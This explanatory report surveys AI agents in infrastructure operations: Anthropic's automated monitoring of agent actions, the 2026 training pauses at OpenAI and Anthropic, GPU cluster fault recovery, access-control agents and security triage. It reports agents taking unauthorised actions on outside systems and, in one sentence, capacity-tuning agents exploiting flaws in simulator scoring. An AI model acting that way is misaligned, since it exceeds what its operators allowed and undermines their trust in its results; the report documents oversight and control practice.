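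The 26% covers R&D as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of operations Claude leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as part of the engineering needed to build a model, so the index may well include some operations work. But neither Mint nor Ghaffary reports a separate figure for infrastructure. If infrastructure made up 10% of the total, Claude could reach 26% overall by leading none of the infrastructure work and 29% of the rest, or all of the infrastructure work and 18% of the rest. Keeping Claude available to customers, which is Palcuie's job, may not count as R&D.

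Another source of error is that Anthropic based the measurement on internal work records, including Slack messages. An agent that posts every step in Slack leaves a much fuller record than an engineer who thinks for an hour and then changes one line. The rise since February is probably real, because this error would have to grow enormously to explain a move from under 1% to 26%, but the exact level is less certain.

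Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A billion decisions a month is about 370 a second, too many for people to approve individually.

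People see very little of this activity. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Human supervision therefore can't mean that a person has looked at each step. These figures don't show that agents change Anthropic's production systems without approval, since most of the billion decisions are presumably trivial, such as opening a file.

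### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after agents in training or testing took unauthorised actions on outside systems. The pauses and later restrictions limited where the most capable models could run and, in some cases, what staff could use them for.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported Anthropic's two weeks later, and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the two.

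| Start | Company | What it stopped or restricted | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | OpenAI | The service that runs isolated environments for training | OpenAI restored it with significant extra restrictions |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The pause lasted two weeks, and some work resumed under stronger controls |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Use of its Astra model outside higher-security research environments | Teams moved much of the computing to other models |
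| Summer | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | The halt was temporary |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | The initial training of its next model | Anthropic moved the start to January at the earliest |

OpenAI's September pause was the most relevant to operations because it also covered internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering event to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th. When OpenAI resumed training its frontier models, it no longer allowed internet access during training.

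For those 11 days, any operations work that depended on the most capable models had to stop, go back to people or move to a weaker model. Neither The Tribune nor NDTV reports which happened, but OpenAI's experience in August suggests that staff would mostly have switched models. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the other models started with nearly three times Astra's allocation and that the total fell by about 2%.

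The pauses are weak evidence about how much OpenAI depends on agents, because an older model can still read logs and write scripts. The company doesn't appear to have shut off every model for those 11 days. If it had, and its clusters had kept running normally, that would have shown that people and fixed rules could still run them.

In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model, but staff could still use existing ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

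According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also temporarily narrowed the range of tasks that one experimental model may do internally. It is testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training any model more capable than its predecessors. During that period, staff can use the new model for safety work but not for research aimed at building more powerful AI.

Operations work is hard to classify under that rule. Finding out why a test failed in the build system is probably allowed, unless the test belongs to the next model's training code. Debugging a training run for a more capable model appears to be forbidden, but the same repair could keep safety experiments running on that cluster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic itself decides what is allowed.

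The commentary also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay. But it accepts that the company rescheduled something, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed the training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

In early December 2026, OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models, and Anthropic was waiting to start training its next one while smaller-scale research continued. Neither company appears to have announced that it was withdrawing agents from routine operations work.

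### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable accounts of agents running the infrastructure behind their models. Google has described AI Operator in detail, and the agent may cover the systems that serve its Gemini models. But Google hasn't published separate results for those systems or said whether the agent responds to faults in training runs.

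Meta's best-known disclosure about automated repair is still FBAR, which predates language-model agents and doesn't show whether agents now make any decisions on the clusters that train Meta's models. xAI doesn't seem to have publicly described how it divides this work between engineers, fixed rules and agents. Any of the three could be using agents as heavily as Anthropic does without having said so.

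## Keeping GPU training clusters running

A large training run usually can't continue if even one GPU fails, whereas a web service can lose a server without users noticing. Engineers split the model and its training data across thousands of GPUs. In each training step, every GPU processes its share, and then the GPUs combine their results to update the model. The step can't finish until all of them have contributed, so if one fails, the others have to wait and the job usually has to restart.

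At this scale, failures are frequent even when the hardware is reliable. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs and had an unexpected interruption roughly every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on a single GPU would run for nearly six years between interruptions.

Operators limit the damage in four ways:

1. The training software regularly saves the state of the model, which is called a checkpoint.
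2. Monitoring programs watch for errors, stalled communication and abnormal results.
3. When they find a bad machine, the cluster software isolates it so that no job can use it.
4. A spare machine takes its place, and the job restarts from the last checkpoint.

A slow GPU also holds back all the others, and is harder to find because nothing crashes. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs at the Chinese technology company Tencent in which such slowdowns wasted 7% of the computing time.

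### Half an hour lost every three hours

Suppose a job fails every 180 minutes on average and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A failure can come at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys 15 minutes of work on average. If finding the bad machine takes 5 minutes and restarting takes 10, each failure wastes 30 minutes, or 16.7% of the time. These numbers are realistic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes as an example of a checkpoint interval and puts the time to locate a fault with a clear error message at 2 to 15 minutes.

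Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save can pause training. In ByteDance's tests, a conventional method paused a job on 8,192 GPUs for 13 seconds per save. With that pause, the example works out as follows:

| Checkpoint interval | Time lost to failures | Time lost to saving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 0.7% | 17.4% |
| 9 minutes | 10.8% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
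| 1 minute | 8.6% | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The job loses about (*T*/2 + *R*)/*M* + *C*/*T* of its time, where *M* is the time between failures, *T* is the checkpoint interval, *C* is the pause for each save and *R* is the time to find the fault and restart. The loss is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*CM*, which is about 9 minutes here. Even if saving were instant and continuous, the job would still lose 8.3% of its time to finding faults and restarting.

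A job that hangs without an error message loses more time, because the GPUs' communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. In this example, a 30-minute wait would double the time lost to a failure.

### Llama 3: three significant manual interventions in 54 days

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the usual baseline for how much of this work needs people. The training job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta's staff or maintenance software initiated 47 planned stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. It attributes 58.7% to GPU faults alone, but that figure seems to be an error, because the counts in the same table give 268 of 419, or 64%.

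Only three interruptions required significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. The job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average.

This automation followed fixed rules. Meta describes timeouts, recordings of the communication between GPUs, and tools that rank the machines most likely to be slow, but no language model that chooses what to do. An agent introduced later could therefore take over at most three significant interventions in 54 days, plus any jobs Meta didn't consider significant. The count presumably also leaves out the work of technicians who replaced broken parts.

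Smaller teams automated less. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, because the training software of the time had no automatic recovery. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that its team also had to resubmit its job after every error. Either an agent or a short script could have saved both groups some work. The Salamandra report notes that the team's scheduling software can queue the next job in advance.

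### ByteRobust: isolate first, explain later

ByteDance built a system called ByteRobust for its own training clusters. Wan and colleagues report that it kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing productive work up to 97% of the time. A one-month job training a more complicated model was productive slightly less of the time.

ByteRobust checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network equipment every 30. If a check clearly identifies a bad machine, the system removes it at once. Otherwise it stops the job and runs hardware tests. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, the system reverts recent changes to the training code.

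As a last resort, ByteRobust reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. For example, it might first divide 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of neighbours and find the fault in the group with machines 12 to 15. It then regroups them by taking every sixth machine, and the fault appears in the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so two rounds of tests are enough to find it.

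Hangs need a different method because every machine appears to be waiting. ByteRobust compares which line of code each process has reached. Most healthy machines are at the same line, so it looks for outliers and removes the whole group of machines they share. In a 9,600-GPU job, it may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this because a few idle machines cost much less than 9,600 idle GPUs.

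None of this requires a language model, and much of it doesn't require knowing the cause. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 32.5% of failures, and simply trying again resolved another 22.7%. In the three-month job, ByteRobust handled 175 incidents:

| What resolved the incident | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a machine after an explicit error | 128 | 73.1% |
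| Installing a planned code or data change | 20 | 11.4% |
| Removing a group of machines after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 8.6% |
| Reverting a code change | 12 | 6.9% |

People still had work to do after ByteRobust intervened. When it reverted a change, the relevant team examined the code while training continued. In one hang, ByteRobust quickly removed six machines, but confirming that two of them had defective GPUs took several days of background testing.

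### Wrong numbers without an error message

Fixed rules work worst when a GPU produces wrong results without reporting an error, known as silent data corruption. One bad value can spread to every GPU when the GPUs combine their results. ByteRobust resolved the most common type of GPU error in 93 seconds on average, but took 71 minutes when the training results became invalid numbers.

Meta had the same difficulty on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions, 37 of which involved numerical errors. Engineers traced those 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and then tested it.

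This job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. But at 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to 10. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Meta changed the training method so that only the group of GPUs containing the fault restarts while the other groups continue. Salpekar and colleagues report that this raises useful time to 80%. Better diagnosis by an agent couldn't have achieved this, because most of the 10 minutes is spent restarting.

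### Where language models help

An agent adds little to a routine restart. Meta's conventional diagnosis tool analyses a job on 32,000 GPUs in under 5 seconds, and in tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A language model is more likely to be useful for unfamiliar faults, which require forming a theory and deciding what to check.

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes an "AI-empowered" system for training on new types of processor, which ran on up to 2,144 of them. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures that the system recovered from automatically rose from 43% to 98%, and the average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. Microsoft attributes the faster recovery to rules. Readers can easily confuse these rules with the language-model agents that the main text also describes, which are for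 finding faulty machines and writing new detection rules. An appendix states that the agents were not yet running online.

Microsoft's engineers used the agents offline, with promising results. When a job on 2,048 processors stopped with invalid numbers, the agents narrowed the search to seven machines and then to one. Isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis. In another case, the agents took an hour to write a rule that distinguishes a hardware memory fault from a programming error with a similar message. Once such a rule passes its tests, conventional software can apply it in seconds without calling a language model again.

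The team also asked language models why some processors kept falling behind the others. The answers led to two causes the team hadn't known about: leftover file data that filled the machines' memory, and Python's automatic memory clean-up running at different times on different processors. Fixing both raised average training speed from 85% to 98% of its peak. If the peak stayed the same, that is about 15% more training from the same hardware, probably more than faster restarts could save on a well-run cluster. The language models supplied only ideas, and engineers made the changes.

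Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, survey this research and separate production results from simulations. Their survey and the papers on the individual systems give this picture:

| System | What the language model does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Improves a rule for placing jobs on machines | Google uses the resulting rule across its fleet |
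| TSGuard | Diagnoses failed AI jobs, using past on-call records | Tested on production incidents |
| SIGMA's chatbot | Answers questions about the cluster | Deployed, 88% correct on 90 test questions |
| SIGMA's fault agents | Find bad machines and write detection rules | Offline use by engineers |
| ARGUS (Tencent) | Would interpret detailed performance records | Agents still in development |
| SchedMate | Estimates job lengths and sorts hardware faults from code errors | Research system |

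AlphaEvolve has the clearest effect on a live cluster, but only through the scheduling rule it designs. It generates many versions of the rule, tests them in a simulator built from past workloads, and keeps the best. The language model doesn't decide where each job goes. Tencent has run the conventional part of ARGUS on more than 10,000 GPUs for over six months. That part narrows the search to a few GPUs, which engineers then examine.

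SchedMate would come closest to replacing the operator. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it finds the first error in a log and gives the surrounding lines to a language model, which determines whether the hardware or the user's code is at fault. The distinction matters because a job with a bug in its code will fail again if it is restarted. If the hardware is at fault, the system can test the part, isolate the machine and restart the job elsewhere.

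*Plumbline* (2026) describes an agent for harder cases. It forms a theory about why a run failed and picks the test that could disprove it using the fewest resources, such as repeating one calculation on an ordinary processor. When the agent runs out of theories that a single job can test, a human reviewer decides what to do.

Shen and colleagues conclude that researchers have evaluated agents' diagnoses of production incidents in AI clusters, but not their fixes. They also found no agents that deal with slow machines or choose how often to save checkpoints. Agents that tune capacity have mostly run in simulators, where several studies found them exploiting flaws in the scoring. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex scaled GPU clusters during its own launch, which would go beyond this research if the model controlled the scaling directly.

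### From repair ticket to replacement part

The broken machine still needs repair after the job restarts. At Microsoft, an operator used to file a ticket and a second team would check the fault by hand, often over several days. In the system that *SIGMA* describes, software opens the ticket and attaches the evidence. The hardware team's software then withdraws the machine and starts the repair or a manual diagnosis. Meanwhile, the training platform switches to a healthy machine and tests it before giving it work.

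Microsoft says the time to return a machine to service fell from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to 5 hours in August. However, this assumes a healthy replacement is immediately available, so it leaves out the physical repair. A technician still has to reseat a component, swap a cable or replace the part at the rack.

Meta is testing whether robots can do some of this. Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*, summarises a report by the magazine WIRED, which relied on anonymous current and former employees. The robots already in service do simple jobs. One moves heavy racks, another keeps track of inventory, and a finger-like device presses a power button when a remote operator asks. The repair work is still on trial:

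- A robotic arm switches servers off and on.
- Two-armed robots in Iowa handle network cables under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.
- An arm on a lifting platform in Ohio reseats components.

Meta is also testing whether the inventory robot can spot failures, but tbreak reports that its camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. Workers have complained that the robots spend too long charging.

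The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from one technician and doesn't measure what robots do now. According to Bai, the technician estimated that a successful robot could take on up to 80% of some people's workload. TechRadar reports this as robots replacing 80% of technicians' jobs, which is a much stronger claim.

Connecting cables is hard for robots even in a factory. Nvidia and Foxconn, which makes AI servers, trained robots to plug in connectors, and ServerNews reports that the robots succeeded 90–95% of the time. A server in the test needed four cables, so if each attempt is independent, a robot would connect all four correctly only 66–81% of the time. A technician in a live data centre must also avoid disturbing working equipment nearby.

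Other operators' robots seem to be further from repair work. Bai mentions Amazon robots that help recycle components, and Fortune (2026) describes robot dogs that patrol data centres, which is security work.

### Enough spares to let repairs wait

With spare machines, a training job doesn't have to wait for a technician. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare machines for the 60 in use, or about 7%. Larger clusters need proportionally fewer, because failures average out. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, or 0.4%.

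ByteDance chooses the number of spare machines by estimating how many machines are likely to fail at once. For example, suppose each of 1,024 machines has a 0.1% chance of failing before the operator can prepare another spare. Three spares would be enough about 98% of the time and four would be enough 99.6% of the time, so four is the fewest that would cover at least 99% of cases. ByteRobust tests the spares and installs their software in advance so they can join a job quickly.

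The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, but a broken network switch can disconnect 32 machines at once, too many for four spares to replace. In that case, ByteRobust uses the spares it has and prepares additional machines before the job can restart. Broken machines also have to be repaired eventually, or the operator runs out of spares.

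## Granting, reviewing and removing access

Suppose that after the faulty password release from the first section, an engineer wants to know which customers it locked out. The answer is in a table of sign-in records that also holds email addresses and locations, and she doesn't have permission to read it. Her request might go through these steps:

| Step | What fixed rules can settle | What needs judgement |
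| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | Her identity, team and manager | Which table and columns would answer her question |
| Check of need | Whether she has done the privacy training | Whether she needs the email addresses at all |
| Decision | Clearly harmless or forbidden requests | Everything in between, usually for the data's owner |
| Time limit | An expiry date, such as 14 days | Whether to extend it |
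| Logging | A record of every query | Whether an odd query was misuse |
| Periodic review | A list of who has access and when they last used it | Whether they still need it |
| Removal | Ending access when it expires or she leaves the company | What to remove when she changes teams |

Software without a language model already does the tasks in the middle column. In its December update, for example, Microsoft (2026) extended time-limited access to the roles that companies define inside their own applications. Rules can also restrict what people do with data after they get it. Meta (2025) described Policy Zones, which blocks any processing that conflicts with the restrictions on a dataset. It covers millions of datasets and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour, far too often for a language model to do the checking.

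People often do the work in the right-hand column badly. Microsoft describes access reviews as a checkbox exercise in which reviewers get long lists with little context and approve everything. An agent could help most with these reviews.

### Meta's agents for data users and data owners

Meta's staff analyse data in a warehouse, a huge collection of tables owned by different teams. Engineers used to find data by asking colleagues, and owners could give access to closely related teams. Meta (2025) argues that this no longer works well because people and AI systems now use data from across the company. It describes two agents, one acting for the person who wants data and one for the team that owns it.

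When the engineer's query fails because the table is restricted, the data-user agent can suggest an unrestricted table or rewrite the query to avoid the restricted columns, which would be enough if she only needs a count of affected accounts. It can also arrange a "partial data preview", which exposes a small amount of data for exploration, or write a permission request and negotiate with the owner's agent.

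Meta explains the preview in the most detail:

1. The data-user agent reads the engineer's profile and recent activity, such as code changes, tasks and incident reports, and infers why she wants the data. If a pipeline failure wakes somebody at midnight, for example, their next queries are probably about that failure.
2. The data-owner agent works out what the query would read. It fetches descriptions of those columns and the owner's written procedure for granting access.
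3. A language model produces a decision and the reasons for it.
4. Conventional software checks the decision against a rule-based calculation of risk.

The system also checks the form of the query, such as whether it asks for totals or a random sample. Each employee has a daily data budget based on how much they typically access.

The agent seems to grant previews on its own, since no person appears in this sequence, although owners can review the decisions afterwards. For full permission requests, Meta said it kept a person in the loop but expected the agents to become more autonomous.

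It's less clear who approves the data-owner agent's other work. The agent handles incoming requests by following the owner's procedure, much as a junior engineer would, according to Meta. It also sets up access rules for the team. If those rules take effect without approval, they matter much more than previews, because a single rule could open a table to hundreds of people.

The agents infer the engineer's purpose partly from things she wrote herself, so an employee who wanted to look up an ex-partner could first create a plausible task about sign-in errors. The daily budget of 1,000 rows limits the damage on any one day, but an employee could still collect 250,000 rows in 250 working days unless the risk rules or the logs exposed the pattern.

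Meta tests the system every day on real past requests, using the activity and profile information that went with them. Owners' past decisions are a questionable standard for accuracy, though, if they approved many requests without much thought. If owners approved 95 of 100 requests, an agent that approved everything would be 95% accurate while granting all five requests that the owners refused. The share of refused requests that the agent would have granted is therefore more informative than overall accuracy, but Meta publishes neither figure.

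Meta also doesn't say how many employees use the agents or what share of requests the agents handle. In its post, Meta says it is "developing" them, while @Scale, which hosts a talk by Meta on the same work, says Meta "developed" them. The daily tests and the tool for owners' feedback suggest a working system but don't show how widely Meta deployed it.

Meta has also built agents that check what people did with their access. *Autonomous Policy Validation* (Huang, 2026) describes agents that analyse logs to investigate possible breaches of the company's user data policy. Huang writes in his summary that they "automate and augment" investigations, so people probably still handle some of them.

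These controls may not help when an agent gives bad advice to someone who already has permission to make changes. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The engineer followed the agent's flawed advice, which let unauthorised employees see sensitive user data.

### The review agent that Microsoft withdrew

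Microsoft built the Access Review Agent for Entra, its product for managing sign-ins and permissions, to stop managers from approving long access lists without reading them. Virtualization Review's *AI Agents Taking Over the World* (2026) listed it among Microsoft's new agents in January. Microsoft then announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 and not release the agent generally. It cited customer feedback, without saying what customers disliked, and said it would apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews.

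The agent looked for signs that somebody no longer needed access. It checked whether they had signed in, left the company or recently changed jobs, and whether they had much in common with the others with the same access. It also considered past reviews and, in some cases, the original request. Then it recommended approving or denying continued access, and the reviewer could question it in Microsoft Teams before deciding.

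A fixed scoring method made the recommendation, and the language model only explained the result and answered questions about it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) described one of the more sophisticated signals, a score for how close a person is to the rest of a group, before the agent existed. A readable explanation might help a careful reviewer, but it could also make a careless one more comfortable clicking "approve".

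The agent also couldn't review roles that control Azure resources or Entra itself, which are the permissions that matter most for running a cluster. It did cover groups, applications and bundles of access. It could process at most 35 decisions per review, so it didn't support the longest lists, which reviewers are most likely to approve without reading.

### Policies that only report

Microsoft's other main Entra agent works on Conditional Access policies, which set the conditions for signing in. A policy might require a company laptop and a second proof of identity before the engineer can open the sign-in records, even though she has permission to read them.

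The Conditional Access Optimization Agent runs every 24 hours. It reads the organisation's policies and sign-in data, and looks for missing protections, overlapping policies and new users whom no policy covers. Microsoft says the agent can review policies, create new ones in "report-only" mode, and suggest other changes for approval. A report-only policy records which sign-ins it would have blocked but doesn't block any. Microsoft says the agent never changes an existing policy without an administrator's explicit approval.

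The agent can therefore create a policy by itself but can't put it into force. This limit is sensible because a bad policy can lock thousands of people out of their accounts, including those who would have to fix it.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes an agent that proposes introducing a new policy in five phases, starting with small groups where disruption would do little harm. An administrator can edit the plan, and must start it and move it from each phase to the next. If the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the policy returns to report-only mode.

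This stop is a fixed rule, and it is the only step in the rollout that changes live access without an administrator. If, for example, the policy blocks 12% of sign-ins in the second phase because some people have old phones, the stop restores their access but also turns off the new requirement for everybody in the first two phases. Microsoft seems to prefer a temporary gap in security to a large lockout, which is reasonable for a policy that didn't exist a week earlier.

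Microsoft made this agent generally available and still documented it in June 2026. In November, Microsoft released a public preview of another, the Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which looks for users whom attackers have targeted and whose sign-ins lack suitable protection. Microsoft says administrators review the agent's recommendations before anything changes, and the resulting policies start in report-only mode. It's unclear whether Microsoft intends the new agent to replace the older one.

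Microsoft reports that more than 83% of preview customers received "actionable recommendations" from the Conditional Access agent in its first few runs. The figure doesn't show how many of those recommendations were right or how many of them customers accepted.

### A trial with 162 administrators

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial with 162 freelance administrators. All three authors work at Microsoft, which sells the agent and presumably paid for the trial. They gave 79 participants the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 worked without them. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the results measure what the agent adds to those tools.

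Participants worked in a simulated small organisation. Each task had a maximum score of 1:

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Reported time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge two similar policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing standard policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan a phased rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policies | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
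| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

The total score rose by 48%, from 45% of the available points to about two thirds. The 43% time saving is partly an estimate, because it adjusts for the extra time the unassisted group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. The unadjusted averages were about 62 minutes without the agent and 40 with it, a saving of 35%.

In its Ignite 2025 announcements, Microsoft called the improvement in finding missing policies "an incredible 204%". The score tripled, but from a very low base. It combines precision and recall. If the two were equal, an administrator using the agent would find 46% of the missing policies and be wrong about 54% of the policies they listed as missing.

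These scores are also relevant to approval steps, which rely on the administrator noticing when something is wrong. To pass the last task, participants needed to choose the right policy and at least half of the right users, and about a quarter of those with the agent still failed. Bono and colleagues don't report how well the agent would have scored alone, so the trial can't show whether participants accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones. They acknowledge that they didn't measure overreliance.

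The trial may overstate the benefit to a large operator. Its four tasks are the ones Microsoft designed the agent to do. The participants were also freelancers who didn't know the organisation, whereas a company's own administrators may remember why a strange exception exists. But a large company has many more policies to search, which could make the agent more useful. The group with the agent had slightly more experience (84% had over three years, against 76%), but experience had a statistically significant effect only on accuracy in the merging task, and the analysis corrected for it there.

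### Role suggestions at OpenAI

OpenAI says that when staff search for a resource in AccessManager, its own access system, GPT-4 suggests roles that would give them access to it. The aim is to direct people to a specific role when they might otherwise request a broad one. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the system gives researchers and developers limited permissions for a limited time.

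People requesting access check the role GPT-4 suggests, and some roles also need approval from several people. The requester's check probably catches only roles that give too little access. An engineer will notice if the suggested role doesn't let her open the sign-in records, but she may not notice, or mind, if it also lets her open the payment records. The quality of GPT-4's suggestion therefore matters more for roles that need no further approval.

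GPT-4 is an old model, and OpenAI may have changed the arrangement. OpenAI has since said it expects models "to soon drive most security work", but that is a forecast about security in general. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a case of a model granting staff access by itself, or figures on how often staff accept the suggestions.

Meta's data agents come closest to such a case at an AI developer, but they cover the data warehouse rather than the clusters that train its models. Anthropic's automated checks, described earlier, control what an agent may do at a given moment, not which permissions an employee holds. It's unclear whether agents decide any staff permissions at Anthropic or Google.

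### Permissions for agents

Agents also need their own permissions, which they can use much faster than people can. In *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, a talk from Meta, Mangtani (2026) warns that data controls designed for people break down when agents work in parallel at machine speed. One problem she lists is "entitlement creep", the gradual build-up of permissions.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent permissions for a single task and can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. An agent can't get authority that its user lacks, and higher-impact actions can require a person's approval. Employees keep their existing access, so this doesn't automate decisions about staff access.

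Microsoft has also begun to automate finding and removing excess permissions. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes daily reports on differences between the permissions people should have and those they do have. Microsoft's *AI is changing access* (2026) advertises a conference session on granting agents permissions "based on intent" and automatically correcting excessive access. Inferring intent seems to call for a language model, but a fixed rule could make the corrections.

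Operators have let agents go further with restarts than with permissions, probably because a bad restart is easier to detect. The alert usually keeps firing after a restart that doesn't work, but if an agent wrongly gives an engineer access to customers' records, everything keeps running and the mistake may stay hidden until somebody misuses the data. That makes it hard for an agent to build up a record of good decisions. The agents at OpenAI and Microsoft mostly prepare decisions for people, by suggesting a role or drafting a policy. Meta's preview seems to be the only access that an agent grants alone, and it exposes a small amount of data at a time.

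## Security operations: sorting alerts, investigating and containing attacks

During the faulty password release from the first section, thousands of sign-ins fail. At 3:12 am, someone successfully signs in to the account of an engineer who can change production, from a country where she has never worked. She may be on holiday, or somebody may have stolen her password. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, has to find out which.

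The case can go through five steps:

1. **Alert:** A fixed rule compares the sign-in with her usual locations and raises an alert.
2. **Triage:** An analyst or an agent decides whether to close the alert or look further. Her calendar and the identity of her laptop may settle it within a minute.
3. **Investigation:** If they don't, somebody finds out what the account has done since 3:12, such as opening customer records, and whether other accounts show the same pattern.
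4. **Containment:** The team locks the account, ends its open sessions and perhaps disconnects the laptop from the network.
5. **Recovery:** The team replaces every password and key the intruder could have copied, rebuilds affected machines and gives the engineer her access back.

A false positive is an alert about something harmless, such as the engineer checking her messages from a hotel. An analyst misses an attack if, for example, an intruder uses her password and the analyst closes the alert because her calendar shows a holiday. Analysts notice false positives every day because they waste time on them, but they may not learn about a missed attack for months.

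### How a 98% accurate agent can miss 40% of attacks

Suppose the team gets 10,000 alerts a month and 50 of them come from real attacks. An agent sorts all 10,000 and is right 98% of the time, so it makes 200 mistakes. At least three very different agents would fit that description:

| Agent, 98% accurate | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts passed on | Alerts left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
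| Equally good at both kinds of alert | 1 of 50 | 199 | 248 |
| Too ready to close alerts | 20 of 50 | 180 | 210 |
| Unable to recognise attacks | 50 of 50 | 150 | 150 |

The second agent misses 40% of the attacks, and the third misses all of them. When attacks are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the agent handles harmless alerts.

Checking a sample of closed alerts doesn't help much either. The second agent closes 9,790 alerts, including the 20 attacks. If an analyst rechecks 200 of them at random, there is about a 66% chance that the sample contains no attacks. Staging 50 fake attacks and counting how many the agent catches would expose the problem much faster, though real attackers may behave differently.

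Few teams seem to track recall, which here means the share of real threats that the AI caught. In a survey by SANS, a security training company, of 536 people whose organisations all use or plan to use AI, only 25% track recall, while 45% track savings in time and cost (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). The second agent in the table would look slightly better than the first on savings, because it leaves people fewer alerts.

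### Google's own security team

Google began by using language models for writing tasks. Google (2024) showed its security teams 50 incident summaries written by people and 50 written by a language model, without saying which were which. The teams rated the model's summaries 10% higher.

By October 2025, Google had agents that summarised complicated security tickets and helped judge whether a piece of code was malicious, according to *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025). It was also introducing agents for sorting alerts. Security engineers were hesitant because they were used to software that carried out steps but not to software that planned them. Google therefore started by giving them a chatbot inside their existing tools, so they could learn where the technology was reliable. It defines what each agent may and may not do, and it was evaluating separate "quality" agents to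 check the others' work. A checking agent might miss the same errors as the agent it checks if both are built on the same model.

Google's detection and response team processes 7 trillion log lines a day with less than 1% requiring human intervention, according to Panther, a security software company that interviewed the team's director, Michael Sinno, for its podcast. The 1% is probably a share of something much smaller than log lines, such as alerts, because 1% of the log lines would be 70 billion a day. Fixed rules presumably also do much of the filtering, so the figure doesn't establish that agents close the other 99%.

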